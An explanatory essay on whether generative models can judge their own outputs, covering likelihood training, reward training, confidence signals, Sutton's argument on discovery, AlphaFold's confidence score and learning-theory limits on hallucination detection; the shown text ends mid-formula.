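# Can a Generative Model Judge Its Own Outputs Beyond the Criterion It Was Trained On?

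## What does a generative model learn, and what would judging its own output mean?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples and produces new items of the same kind, such as text, images, computer code or designs for molecules. Chatbots run on generative models of text, called language models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim that all these systems share. The examples came from an unknown probability distribution, and training adjusts a neural network until the network's distribution is close to it. The model generates an item by drawing it from the network's distribution.

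People who use generative models usually want more than outputs that resemble the training examples. They want a correct answer, a well-written paragraph, or an idea nobody has had before. Whether a model can judge if its own output meets such a standard depends on what it learned in training.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Repeating this many times over an enormous corpus produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text.

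The quantity that training improves is the training criterion. For a base model it is likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to a whole text, and statisticians call the method maximum likelihood. The probability of a text is a product with one factor per token, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Raising the probability of each next token is equivalent to raising the probability of whole documents, as Cao and Vempala (2025) note in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. In practice, training minimises the average of −log P(actual next token | everything before it).

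Suppose the entire training corpus consists of two lines:

> The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932.
> The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923.

If we ignore the words that the lines share and count each year as one token, a model that gives each year a probability of one half scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other split does better. A model that gives 0.9 to 1932, the true date, and 0.1 to 1923 scores 0.09, and one that rules out 1923 scores zero. The model that reproduces the proportions in the corpus scores best. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls these proportions the empirical next-token distribution.

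In real corpora, unlike this one, the true date of a famous bridge appears in far more documents than any wrong date, so likelihood favours the truth wherever the truth is common. A neural network also uses the same weights for every context, because it cannot keep a separate tally for each. Training on text about one bridge therefore changes its predictions about others, and the model can continue a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data.

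Still, the criterion does not mark any continuation as wrong. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), a study of the pretraining objective, analyzes a single update. The update raises the probability of the token that came next, and every other token loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. A true continuation that the document's author did not write therefore loses probability in the same way as a false one.

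*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting the distribution of text leads a base model to produce errors even when the training data contain none. Its standard example is a person's birthday, for which one date is right and 364 are wrong. If the corpus never gives the date, a model cannot infer it from patterns in the rest of the text. Researchers call a fluent but false output a hallucination.

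Next-token prediction nevertheless achieves more than the two-line corpus suggests. Cao and Vempala proved that, for one family of neural networks, minimising the next-token loss gives a model whose output can't be told apart from the training text by any checker of limited size that looks at a limited window of tokens. If the corpus held only correct derivations and such a checker could recognise them, the model would produce mostly correct derivations. The checker only has to exist; nobody needs to find it or show it to the model. The theorem covers only what the model writes, so it leaves open whether the same model could pick out the faulty derivation from two that someone else wrote.

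### How image models learn

Most current image generators are diffusion models. In training, random noise is added to a picture and a network learns to recover the clean version. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The training criterion is the average error in the recovered pictures. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, recall that a network with the lowest possible error on its training set would only return copies of the training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) also starts from this puzzle. Levine and Weiss trained several versions of a standard network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces, varying the number of layers that shrink the image, which sets how much of the picture the network takes in at once. With four such layers, the output was mostly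 copies. With three, the usual setting, the network produced fairly realistic faces that matched no training image, and with two, the faces were badly distorted. Since the data and the criterion were the same throughout, the new faces came from the particular way in which the network fell short of the lowest possible error.

### How reward training changes the criterion

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. It produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about an internet gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. Much of that further training is reward training. The model produces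 whole responses, something scores them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The score can come from human preference. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the usual formula, in which r is the reward and e the base of natural logarithms:

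P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so the comparisons can show that A is better than B but not that A is good. They also don't record why the rater made a choice. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rater compared two answers about who is president of South Africa. One was "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was both longer and correct, but the label does not record whether the reason was accuracy, length or courtesy.

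The score can instead be a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a program that tests whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests. Such a check takes little compute, returns the same result every time, and is hard to game as long as passing it really is the goal. But it only works for tasks that a program can check, which mostly excludes helpfulness in open conversation. For tasks that a program can't check, some developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit requirements, and have a model judge (a language model that scores outputs) mark each requirement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

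Reward training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. A base model's probability for a sentence estimates how often such text occurs. Reward training changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a filter on top, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Afterwards, the probability also reflects what earned reward.

### Correct, good and new

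Asking whether an output is "good" can combine at least three questions, about its correctness, quality and novelty. A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is correct if each step follows from the ones before, high-quality if it is clear, concise and worth reading, and novel if nobody has given that argument before.

A mathematical argument can have any two of correctness, originality and elegance without the third. A language model can readily reproduce Euclid's proof, which is correct and, most mathematicians would say, beautiful, but the proof is more than two thousand years old, so reproducing it is not a discovery. A model might instead produce forty pages of case analysis that are valid and original but poor exposition. Or it might produce a short, elegant and original argument that is wrong because it divides by zero.

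The three demands also call for different evidence. Checking correctness requires the proof and the rules of logic. Checking novelty requires comparing the proof with what other people have done, because the same proof was new when someone first wrote it and is not new now. The evidence for quality is the judgment of readers, who disagree with one another.

Correctness comes in more than one form. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual checking (is Paris the capital of France?) from computational checking (does this solution satisfy the equations?) and from aesthetic judgment. A model's knowledge of a fact can come from particular sentences in its training data. The ability to check a calculation seems to draw on examples spread widely across that data, and aesthetic judgment probably draws on examples spread more widely still.

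### Four places to read a judgment

A model's judgment of its own output might show up in four places.

- The probability the model assigned to the output. Long texts get tiny probabilities whatever their merit, so a common version takes the geometric mean over the tokens, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes as exp((1/m) × Σ ln P(token)) for an answer of m tokens. Kalai and colleagues use a simpler test in their theory, and count an output as valid when its probability exceeds a fixed threshold.
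- The verdict the model gives when someone asks for one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two forms. One asks for a number between 0 and 1. The other shows the model the question with its proposed answer, asks for the single word "True" or "False", and computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the probabilities of those two words.
- The agreement among repeated samples. One puts the same question to the model ten times, say, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. Where answers are sentences, the method first groups the replies that mean the same thing.
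- The model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a text. Researchers train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right.

These readings have different requirements. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking for a verdict or comparing samples requires only the model's text output, although ten samples take ten times as much compute as one. Reading probabilities requires a provider that reveals them, and a probe requires access to the model's internals, which many commercial systems don't allow.

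They also differ in how clearly they count as the model's own judgment. The clearest case is a verdict the model gives when asked, which researchers call self-verification when it concerns the correctness of the model's own answer. The form of the request matters even in this case. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked for a number, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer scored one point, a wrong one minus two, and a pass zero. Answering scores better than passing on average only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so the choice indicates whether the model's confidence is above that level without asking the model to state it. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, agreement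 and probes are not interchangeable, although researchers often treat them as if they were.

A probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, is a doubtful case of a model judging its own output. Someone usually has to supply labelled examples, and the labels determine what the probe detects. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, not whether they were true. If a probe for correctness succeeds, the activations carry information about correctness, but the researcher's classifier turns that information into a judgment.

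Researchers developed these readings mostly to judge correctness, and the readings fit the other two demands less well. If ten samples all contain the same research idea, the idea may be sound, but it may equally be obvious. Low probability is also ambiguous, since original and garbled sentences are both improbable.

### What "beyond the criterion" means

A judgment goes beyond the training criterion when it tracks a property that training did not directly score. Which properties qualify therefore depends on the model's training.

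| Training criterion | Does it score correctness? | Does it score quality? | Does it score novelty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the training text | Only as far as the text is right | Only as far as the text is good | No |
| Human preference | Only where raters notice errors | Yes, as raters see it | Only if raters happen to value it |
| Verifiable reward | Yes, where a check exists | Not unless the check includes it | No, a familiar answer earns full marks |

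Telling true statements from false ones is already beyond the criterion a base model was trained on. For a model with extensive training on verifiable rewards in mathematics, recognising a wrong answer to a similar problem is much closer to the training criterion, though spotting a flaw in a legal argument might still be far from it.

The experiment by Davidson and colleagues shows how one can test for such a step. They invented facts, for instance that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained models on sentences stating those facts, without any questions about them. They then asked the models both to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, which this training did not score, rose before the models could name the cure. The step is modest, since the models had the relevant sentences in their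 training data and had very likely been trained on other yes-or-no questions earlier. A model judging an idea it has just produced would have no sentence in its training data stating whether that idea is correct.

A reading can track a property too weakly to be useful. If nine in ten proposed answers are right, a checker that approves everything is 90 percent accurate but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best fixed reply before crediting a model with skill. Confidence scores can mislead in a similar way. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning will be right on average but will never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

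The rarer good outputs are, the stronger the signal has to be. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 10 are correct, and its self-verification passes nine of the correct ones and 5 percent of the rest. About 50 wrong proofs pass (false acceptances), so only about 15 percent of the passing proofs are correct, up from 1 percent before the check. This saves a lot of work for someone with a fast proof checker, but a reader who relied on a passing proof without checking it further would be wrong about five times in six.

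## Why might a model trained to imitate be unable to evaluate what it makes?

The proof example assumed a model that can check its own proofs with some success. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), argues that a model cannot gain this ability by learning from examples alone. He made this argument in a recorded talk for a workshop of the SAIR Foundation, which focuses on AI in science and mathematics. The talk was posted online around the end of May 2026.

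### Sutton's argument

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton argues that the outputs of language models and image generators are never new and good at the same time. In his account, they are good when they follow the training examples, because people or nature supplied those. Anything new in them comes from chance, since the program draws each step at random. Nobody wants this randomness in a summary or a factual answer, and Sutton equates it with hallucination.

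Sutton's larger claim is about discovery, which he defines as trying many things, seeing which work and keeping the best. He calls these steps variation, evaluation and selective retention, and he finds them in natural selection, scientific method, the way animals learn from reward, and programs that search through possible moves. A generative model has variation, because its outputs differ from run to run. But its pretraining was supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce the output that goes with each example input, as in next-token prediction. Sutton says this "leaves it no way at runtime to evaluate what it generates", runtime being when people are using the model. Without evaluation, the model has no basis for choosing which outputs to keep, so valuable new ones are lost along with the worthless ones.

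The claims about novelty and evaluation don't fit together perfectly. Suppose someone asks an image generator for fifty pictures and keeps the best. Sutton counts this as a discovery by the whole process, including the user. But choosing a picture doesn't improve it, so if the chosen picture is good and new, it already was when the model produced it. On Sutton's own account, then, it can't be literally true that a model's outputs are "never both" good and new. A more defensible claim is that a generator only occasionally produces something both good and new, and can't recognize it.

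Sutton's criticism does not cover all AI systems. His exceptions include AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program whose 37th move in a 2016 game of Go surprised expert players; AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He says these systems can make discoveries because they have additional features, above all evaluation based on a clear objective available to the system. A chess move can be judged by whether it leads to checkmate, and a mathematical step by whether it leads to a proof. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* adds that code can be judged by whether it runs correctly and passes its tests.

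He also acknowledges that developers have augmented some language models so they no longer depend on supervised learning alone, and he says the limitation applies only to whatever still does. That is a large concession, since most current chatbots have also been trained with rewards.

### Campbell's theory and the verification principle

Sutton credits the three steps to earlier writers, including the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that creative thought proceeds by "blind variation and selective retention". Cziko quotes Campbell's premises in *Without Miracles*, which extends the theory to many fields. Campbell held that blind variation and selective retention lie behind every genuine increase in knowledge, and that they require a way to introduce variation, a consistent selection process, and a way to preserve what is selected. He reasoned that going beyond existing knowledge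 means exploring without knowing what will work, because a thinker who already knew which idea would succeed would only be using existing knowledge.

"Blind" variation is easily mistaken for random variation. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that his earlier work made this mistake and that Campbell never required variation to be random. Sutton similarly argues that a good scientist doesn't choose theories to test at random, so the variation is partly informed, but some uncertainty about where the answer lies has to remain or there is nothing to discover.

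Simonton turns this into a formula for how creative an idea is for the person who has it:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the person comes up with the idea straight away, u is how useful the idea proves to be, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. The formula treats originality and usefulness as separate quantities, so an idea can be both highly original and highly useful, though Simonton expects highly creative ideas to be rare.

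Gabora (2013) argues, against Campbell's scheme, that an artist's sketches are not a single generation of variants from which the best is selected, because making one sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next. If that is right, human creators don't keep variation and evaluation apart either. A language model's lack of a separate evaluation step would then be weaker evidence that it doesn't evaluate, since each token it writes also changes the probabilities of the tokens that could follow.

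The talk also draws on an earlier essay of Sutton's, *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), which proposed that an AI can build up and maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. Sutton was criticizing the large hand-built databases of the time, which held statements such as "Birds have wings" but could not check them, so people had to find and fix the errors. In a companion essay written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) pointed out that it is easy to write that there is a book on the table, but very complex to spell out the sights and touches that would verify it. A language model has been trained on many sentences about books on tables but has had none of those sensations.

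The 2001 essay also treats verification as something a system can do at one level but not at another. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, verified its choice of move by searching through what would follow. Because it couldn't search to the end of the game, it scored the positions it reached with a function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring function. Sutton still counted Deep Blue as verifying its moves. By that reasoning, a language model that tested its answers against a standard it could not assess would also be verifying something.

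### Learned rules produce answers that are new and correct

Sutton's choice between random and copied leaves out outputs that follow from a learned rule. Suppose a model has seen several thousand worked additions, none of which was 48,317 + 26,945, and has learned to add column by column. Starting from the right, 7 + 5 is 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. Then 1 + 4 + 1 is 6, 3 + 9 is 12 (write 2, carry 1), 8 + 6 + 1 is 15 (write 5, carry 1), and 4 + 2 + 1 is 7. The answer, 75,262, is correct and appears nowhere in the model's examples. It isn't random either, because a program that always took the most probable digit would get the same result. Random sampling could only introduce errors here. If the model gave each correct digit a probability of 0.99, sampling would get all five right about 95 percent of the time.

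Cziko recounts Noam Chomsky's argument that most of the sentences people say are ones they have never heard or spoken before, and that a finite brain can produce them only by having rules. The new faces from Levine and Weiss's networks are a similar case for images.

Sutton could reply that a sum is not a discovery, and Simonton's formula supports this. Anyone who can add knows in advance that the procedure will give the right answer, so v is 1 and the creativity score is zero. A better test is a problem where the rule doesn't lead straight to the answer, such as finding the three-digit number that equals 11 times the sum of its digits. There are 900 candidates. 209 fails because 2 + 0 + 9 = 11 and 11 × 11 = 121. 198 is the only one that works, since 1 + 9 + 8 = 18 and 11 × 18 = 198.

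Here the model evaluates its guesses using arithmetic it learned from worked examples. At runtime, it can make a guess, apply the rule to it, and keep or reject it. This works because the question includes the criterion for success, which is the kind of objective Sutton asks for. It would not work for judging whether a short story is good, because nobody can write down the test.

### Imitating evaluation

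Training text also contains many evaluations. People post corrections to each other's mathematics, teachers mark homework, reviewers explain why a paper's conclusion doesn't follow, and programmers report bugs. To predict the next word of "2 + 0 + 9 = 11, and 11 × 11 = 121, so 209 is", a model has to give a high probability to something like "wrong". Training on likelihood improves the prediction of these verdicts just as it improves the prediction of other text, so a model trained only to imitate may learn to imitate evaluation.

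In Campbell's theory, an attempt can be tested against a substitute for its real consequences. Cziko illustrates this with a blind man who has to find his way out of a strange house. At first he can only feel along the walls and risk falling down the stairs. With a cane he can probe for the stairs, and the cane's tap stands in for the fall. Campbell thought people test ideas in their minds the same way, against "a vicarious criterion substituting for an external state of affairs". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* calls such a criterion a vicarious selector, meaning knowledge kept in memory from past selection that screens new attempts before the environment does. An evaluator learned from other people's recorded successes and failures fits that description quite well. Sutton's argument is stricter on this point than Campbell's theory, which he borrows from.

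A model that judges its outputs by imitating reviewers may judge them badly. It learns what a reviewer would write, including the reviewer's mistakes. Most corrections in its training text concern errors that people make, and its own errors may look different. Worked checks in textbooks nearly always succeed, so the model might learn that "let us check" is usually followed by confirmation. Learning theorists have results on the extreme case, in which a checker learns only from correct examples.

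Cziko raises the more general difficulty that knowledge which once usefully narrowed the search can turn out to be false, as the belief that the universe revolves around the Earth did. A model trained on the astronomy of 1500 would probably have judged Copernicus wrong. A human astronomer with the same books would have been in much the same position, so the difficulty limits what a learned evaluator can recognise but doesn't stop it from evaluating.

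Retention is less of an obstacle than it may seem. A model that tries 209 in a reply, rejects it and settles on 198 goes through all of Sutton's steps within a single text. It keeps the result only as long as the text lasts, because its weights don't change.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is on Sutton's list of systems capable of discovery, but it is the most awkward case for his argument because it learned largely from examples. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that the network can reach high accuracy with only supervised learning on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. They tested it on 3,144 protein chains whose structures entered the archive after the training data ended, leaving out proteins with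 a close relative in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, about the width of a carbon atom. These predictions were new to the model and mostly correct, and it needed no random departure from the data to produce them.

AlphaFold also has no outside objective at runtime. When it predicts the shape of an unstudied protein, it has no measurement to compare the prediction with, only a confidence score. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes how AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, produces this score. During training, one part of the network learned to predict how closely each predicted structure would agree with the experimental one. The same part then scores new predictions. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the score and the true accuracy.

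They also used the score to improve the network. They predicted structures for about 350,000 protein sequences, kept a subset in which the network had high confidence, and trained a fresh copy on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. The new copy was considerably more accurate. This procedure both evaluates the network's outputs and retains some of them, and its evaluator came from supervised learning.

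Sutton does not name the feature he credits AlphaFold with. If it is the confidence score, learning from examples can give a system a way to evaluate its outputs at runtime. If the score doesn't count as evaluation, it is unclear why AlphaFold is on the list.

A model trained to imitate might be unable to evaluate its own outputs because its training examples don't include its own mistakes. AlphaFold's confidence score was trained on cases that paired the network's own predictions with experimental answers, so the training data included the size of each error. Supervised learning can therefore produce an evaluator when it has such examples. In next-token prediction, by contrast, the model is never graded on a whole answer that it wrote. Whether ordinary text is a good enough substitute is still an empirical question.

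Even an evaluator with that training has clear weaknesses. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) studied a later version, AlphaFold 3, in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. Users commonly generate five candidate structures for a protein and keep the one with the highest confidence. They found that this candidate was the most accurate of the five at most 35 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. The correlation of 0.76 is consistent with this result because it measures how well the score separates easy proteins from hard ones. Choosing among five attempts at one protein requires finer distinctions, and the choice matters less when the attempts are nearly alike.

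In a more worrying test, Feldman and colleagues replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With 20 percent of the sequence changed, the average confidence was still 0.62, above the 0.6 that users commonly take as a sign of a reliable prediction. With 40 percent changed, the predicted structures of single-chain proteins on average kept the same overall fold. These predictions were compared with AlphaFold's predictions for the original proteins, not with experiments, so for most of the 200 nobody knows the true structure after the changes. But the predictions changed just as little for 15 further proteins that experiments have shown to switch shape, even when the replacements targeted the places responsible for the switch. Confidence was also higher when the training data contained a better matching structure. An evaluator like that may be least reliable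 on unfamiliar cases, where discoveries are most likely.

### A model and the system around it

AlphaFold's confidence score is part of the network, whereas much of the evaluation in Claude Code happens outside the language model. *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, describes the usual design of such agents. A program runs the language model in a loop. At each turn the model receives the user's request, the latest result from its environment and a summary of earlier turns, and it writes some reasoning and a piece of code. The program executes the code and adds the outcome to the text that the model reads next. Franceschelli and Musolesi stress that the whole system is an application with a language model at its core, although people often call it a language model.

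The same underlying model can therefore take part in quite different processes.

| Arrangement | Source of variation | Evaluation at runtime | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one reply without checking | Random sampling | None | The one reply |
| Language model that tries and checks answers within a reply | Successive attempts | Verdicts learned in training | The answer it settles on |
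| Image generator and a user | Random sampling | The user's preference | The chosen picture |
| AlphaFold | Several candidate structures | Learned confidence score | The top-ranked structure |
| Coding agent | Successive versions of the code | Test results | Code that passes |

Sutton's argument is strongest against a model that gives one reply without checking it, and he says it doesn't apply to the coding agent. Citing the talk as proof that AI built on language models can't make discoveries mistakes a claim about the model for a claim about the whole system. Franceschelli and Musolesi are sceptical about how far such creativity extends, but they accept that agents already produce valuable, novel and surprising results.

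The opposite mistake is to credit the model with what the system did. If an agent writes twelve versions of a function and the twelfth passes the tests, the tests identified the correct version. That success gives no reason to think the model could have picked it out without them.

For the bare model, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Sutton draws. Next-token prediction doesn't require an evaluator that can find errors the training text wouldn't reveal, so we can't assume that a model has one. But the model may still have some means of evaluation. The search for 198 needs only arithmetic that a model could learn from examples, and some of its training text is evaluation. How well such learned judgment works has to be measured for each task.

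In practice, the model and the system around it can also be hard to separate. Coding agents often write their own tests. A computer runs the tests, so the pass or fail result comes from outside the model, but the model chose what to test. If it misread the user's request, the tests may contain the same mistake as the code, so the code would pass.

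## Can correct examples alone teach a model to recognise errors?

Next-token prediction trains a model to raise the probability of text that people wrote, and no continuation is labelled as wrong. Learning theorists study a pure form of this situation, in which a program sees any number of correct examples and never an incorrect one. They have found that such a program can learn to produce new correct items under very general conditions, but usually cannot learn to recognise incorrect ones.

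### Gold's guessing game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a game between a learner and an opponent, recounted in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). Both players know a numbered list of candidate sets, which may be infinitely long. The opponent secretly picks one as the true set and reveals its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether the guess was right. The learner wins if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it never knows it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit. He had in mind sets containing all the sentences of a language, but the true set could equally contain all true statements.

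Suppose the learner must choose between the set of all numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the sets "1 to n", one for each n. If "all numbers" were not a candidate, the learner could succeed by always guessing "1 to the largest number seen so far". With "all numbers" included, that strategy fails when the truth is "all numbers", because the guess keeps growing and is never right. A learner that starts by guessing "all numbers" fails when the truth is "1 to n", because no correct example will ever contradict the guess.

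In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of candidates allow identification. Every candidate must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its members that no candidate strictly inside it fully contains. For "1 to 7" the single number 7 is a tell-tale, because any candidate containing 7 contains all of 1 to 7. "All numbers" has no tell-tale, because if M is the largest number in a finite set, "1 to M" contains the whole set and lies strictly inside "all numbers".

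Finite lists of languages always meet Angluin's condition, but most infinite lists of interest don't. Even the list of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, fails it.

### Producing correct items without knowing the truth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the game but changed the learner's task. After each example, the learner now outputs an item it hasn't seen, and it wins if every output belongs to the truth from some point on. Every candidate must be infinite, or the learner could run out of new items. They proved that one program wins on every numbered list of candidates, including the lists where identification is impossible.

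*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an example in which a learner can generate correct outputs without being able to recognise errors. The true set is either all the integers or, for some integer i, the integers from i upward. If the first example is 12, then 13 must also be in the true set. A learner that always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen never makes a mistake, even though it can't find out whether the true set starts at −40 or includes every integer.

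Most lists offer no such obvious safe choice, so the general method works through the candidates in order. At step t it takes the first t candidates and discards those missing any example seen so far. A remaining candidate is critical if it is contained in every remaining candidate before it on the list. The method then outputs a new item from the last critical candidate.

Any earlier candidate that lacks part of the truth is eventually ruled out, because the opponent has to reveal the missing part. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the truth, so the truth becomes and stays critical. The last critical candidate is then either the truth or a subset of it, so every output from then on is correct.

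This learner never evaluates its outputs and gets no feedback on them, yet from some point on they are all new and correct.

### Detecting errors is as hard as naming the truth

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added another task to the game. The opponent now also fixes the set of items that a model can output. The learner becomes a detector, which may ask whether the model can output any particular item. After each example, it reports whether the model can err by outputting an item outside the truth. The detector wins if its reports are right from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can win on a list exactly when identification is possible on it.

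The list of "all numbers" and "1 to n" shows why. Suppose the model can output every number. If the truth is "all numbers", the model never errs, but if the truth is "1 to 7", it errs on every number above 7. The examples 4, 1, 7 and 2 fit both possibilities. More examples don't help, because if the largest so far is M, "1 to M" and "all numbers" both still fit, and the model errs under the first but not the second.

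The detector might still win by guessing well, since it only has to be right eventually. But the opponent can defeat any strategy.

1. The opponent shows the number 1 over and over until the detector reports that the model errs. The detector has to do so at some point, because if the 1s went on for ever the truth would be "1 to 1" and the model would err.
2. The opponent then shows 2 over and over until the detector reports an error again, and continues in the same way with 3, 4 and so on.
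3. Over the whole game the opponent reveals every number, so the truth is "all numbers" and the model never errs. The detector has wrongly reported an error infinitely many times.

A detector can be certain of an error if it also sees incorrect examples labelled as such. For example, if 8 is labelled as not in the set and the detector finds that the model outputs 8, it can report an error that no later example can overturn. Karbasi and colleagues proved that labels are enough for every numbered list of candidates. In this version, the opponent must eventually present every item, correct or not, with its label. The detector reports an error once it meets an item that is labelled incorrect and that the model can output. If the truth is "all numbers", no such item appears, so the detector is right never to report an error, although it can never be certain.

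The proof that detection is as hard as identification has two halves. Given a program that wins Gold's game, a detector can compare the model's outputs with the program's current guess, checking more items at each step. Given a detector, a learner can identify the true set by treating each candidate set as if it were a model's outputs. The examples rule out candidates that lack a true item, while the detector rules out those that contain a false one. Eventually, the first candidate to pass both checks is the true set.

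The theorem concerns a detector that must work for any model, so it doesn't rule out a model judging its own outputs. For example, the learner that always outputs one more than the largest integer seen never errs, so a detector could be right about it just by approving everything.

The verdict also applies to the model as a whole, whereas a user would want a verdict on a new statement that is right most of the time. The theorem doesn't settle whether correct examples can provide that. For a single statement, a detector can eventually succeed by rejecting the statement until it appears among the examples, because a true statement eventually will and a false one never will, but this doesn't help it judge new statements. For a whole model, Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a language model usually gives every string some positive probability.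 Strictly speaking, it can therefore output every falsehood, so asking whether it ever errs isn't useful.

### The cost of never being wrong

The learner that outputs one more than the largest integer seen will never output a number below its examples, even if the truth contains infinitely many such numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same problem in their general method, which may draw its outputs from thinner and thinner parts of the truth. Researchers who build image generators use the term "mode collapse" for an extreme form of this problem, where the generator produces only a few kinds of picture.

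In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could avoid errors and still produce every correct item it hasn't seen, a property called breadth. They proved this impossible on any list that doesn't allow identification, for a large class of generators that includes all those that write one token at a time.

An example with integers shows why. If the true set is the integers from −3 upward, a generator with breadth and no errors must not be able to output −4, but if the true set is all integers, it must be able to. The generator's possible outputs therefore match the true set exactly, so anyone who could inspect all of them could identify that set.

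The follow-up paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, extends the result to every kind of generator. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of correct items helps only a little, since the goal remains impossible even for the regular languages. The paper also considers a weaker goal, in which some performance measure, such as the hallucination rate, is strictly better for the truth than for every other candidate. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this too is possible only where Angluin's condition holds, so on most lists no such measure reliably singles out the truth.

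Labelled errors remove this barrier too, because Gold had already shown that they make identification possible on every list.

| Task | From correct examples alone | With labelled errors as well |
|---|---|---|
| Name the truth | Only where Angluin's condition holds | Every list |
| Produce new correct items | Every list of infinite sets | Every list of infinite sets |
| Produce all correct items and no others | Only where Angluin's condition holds | Every list |
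| Report whether a model ever errs | Only where Angluin's condition holds | Every list |

Several papers from 2026 relax these all-or-nothing standards. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets a generator keep making errors indefinitely but limits the fraction of steps at which they occur. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) scores a generator by precision, the share of its outputs that are correct, and recall, the share of the truth that it covers. These measures are closer to how people assess real models, where the error rate matters and nobody expects errors to stop entirely. Karbasi and colleagues list the corresponding problem for detection as open, namely whether a detector could tell if a model's errors are denser than some threshold.

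### A base model as a classifier

Training pushes a base model towards breadth, because ruling out any text in the corpus gives the worst possible likelihood. The model therefore can't avoid errors by producing only a narrow range of safe text. Kalai and colleagues calculated the effect on errors by treating the base model as a classifier.

The classifier's test mixes two kinds of text in equal parts. Half are valid texts from the distribution that the training data came from, which the theory assumes to contain no errors. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from all the plausible ones. The classifier accepts a text when the base model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

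error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

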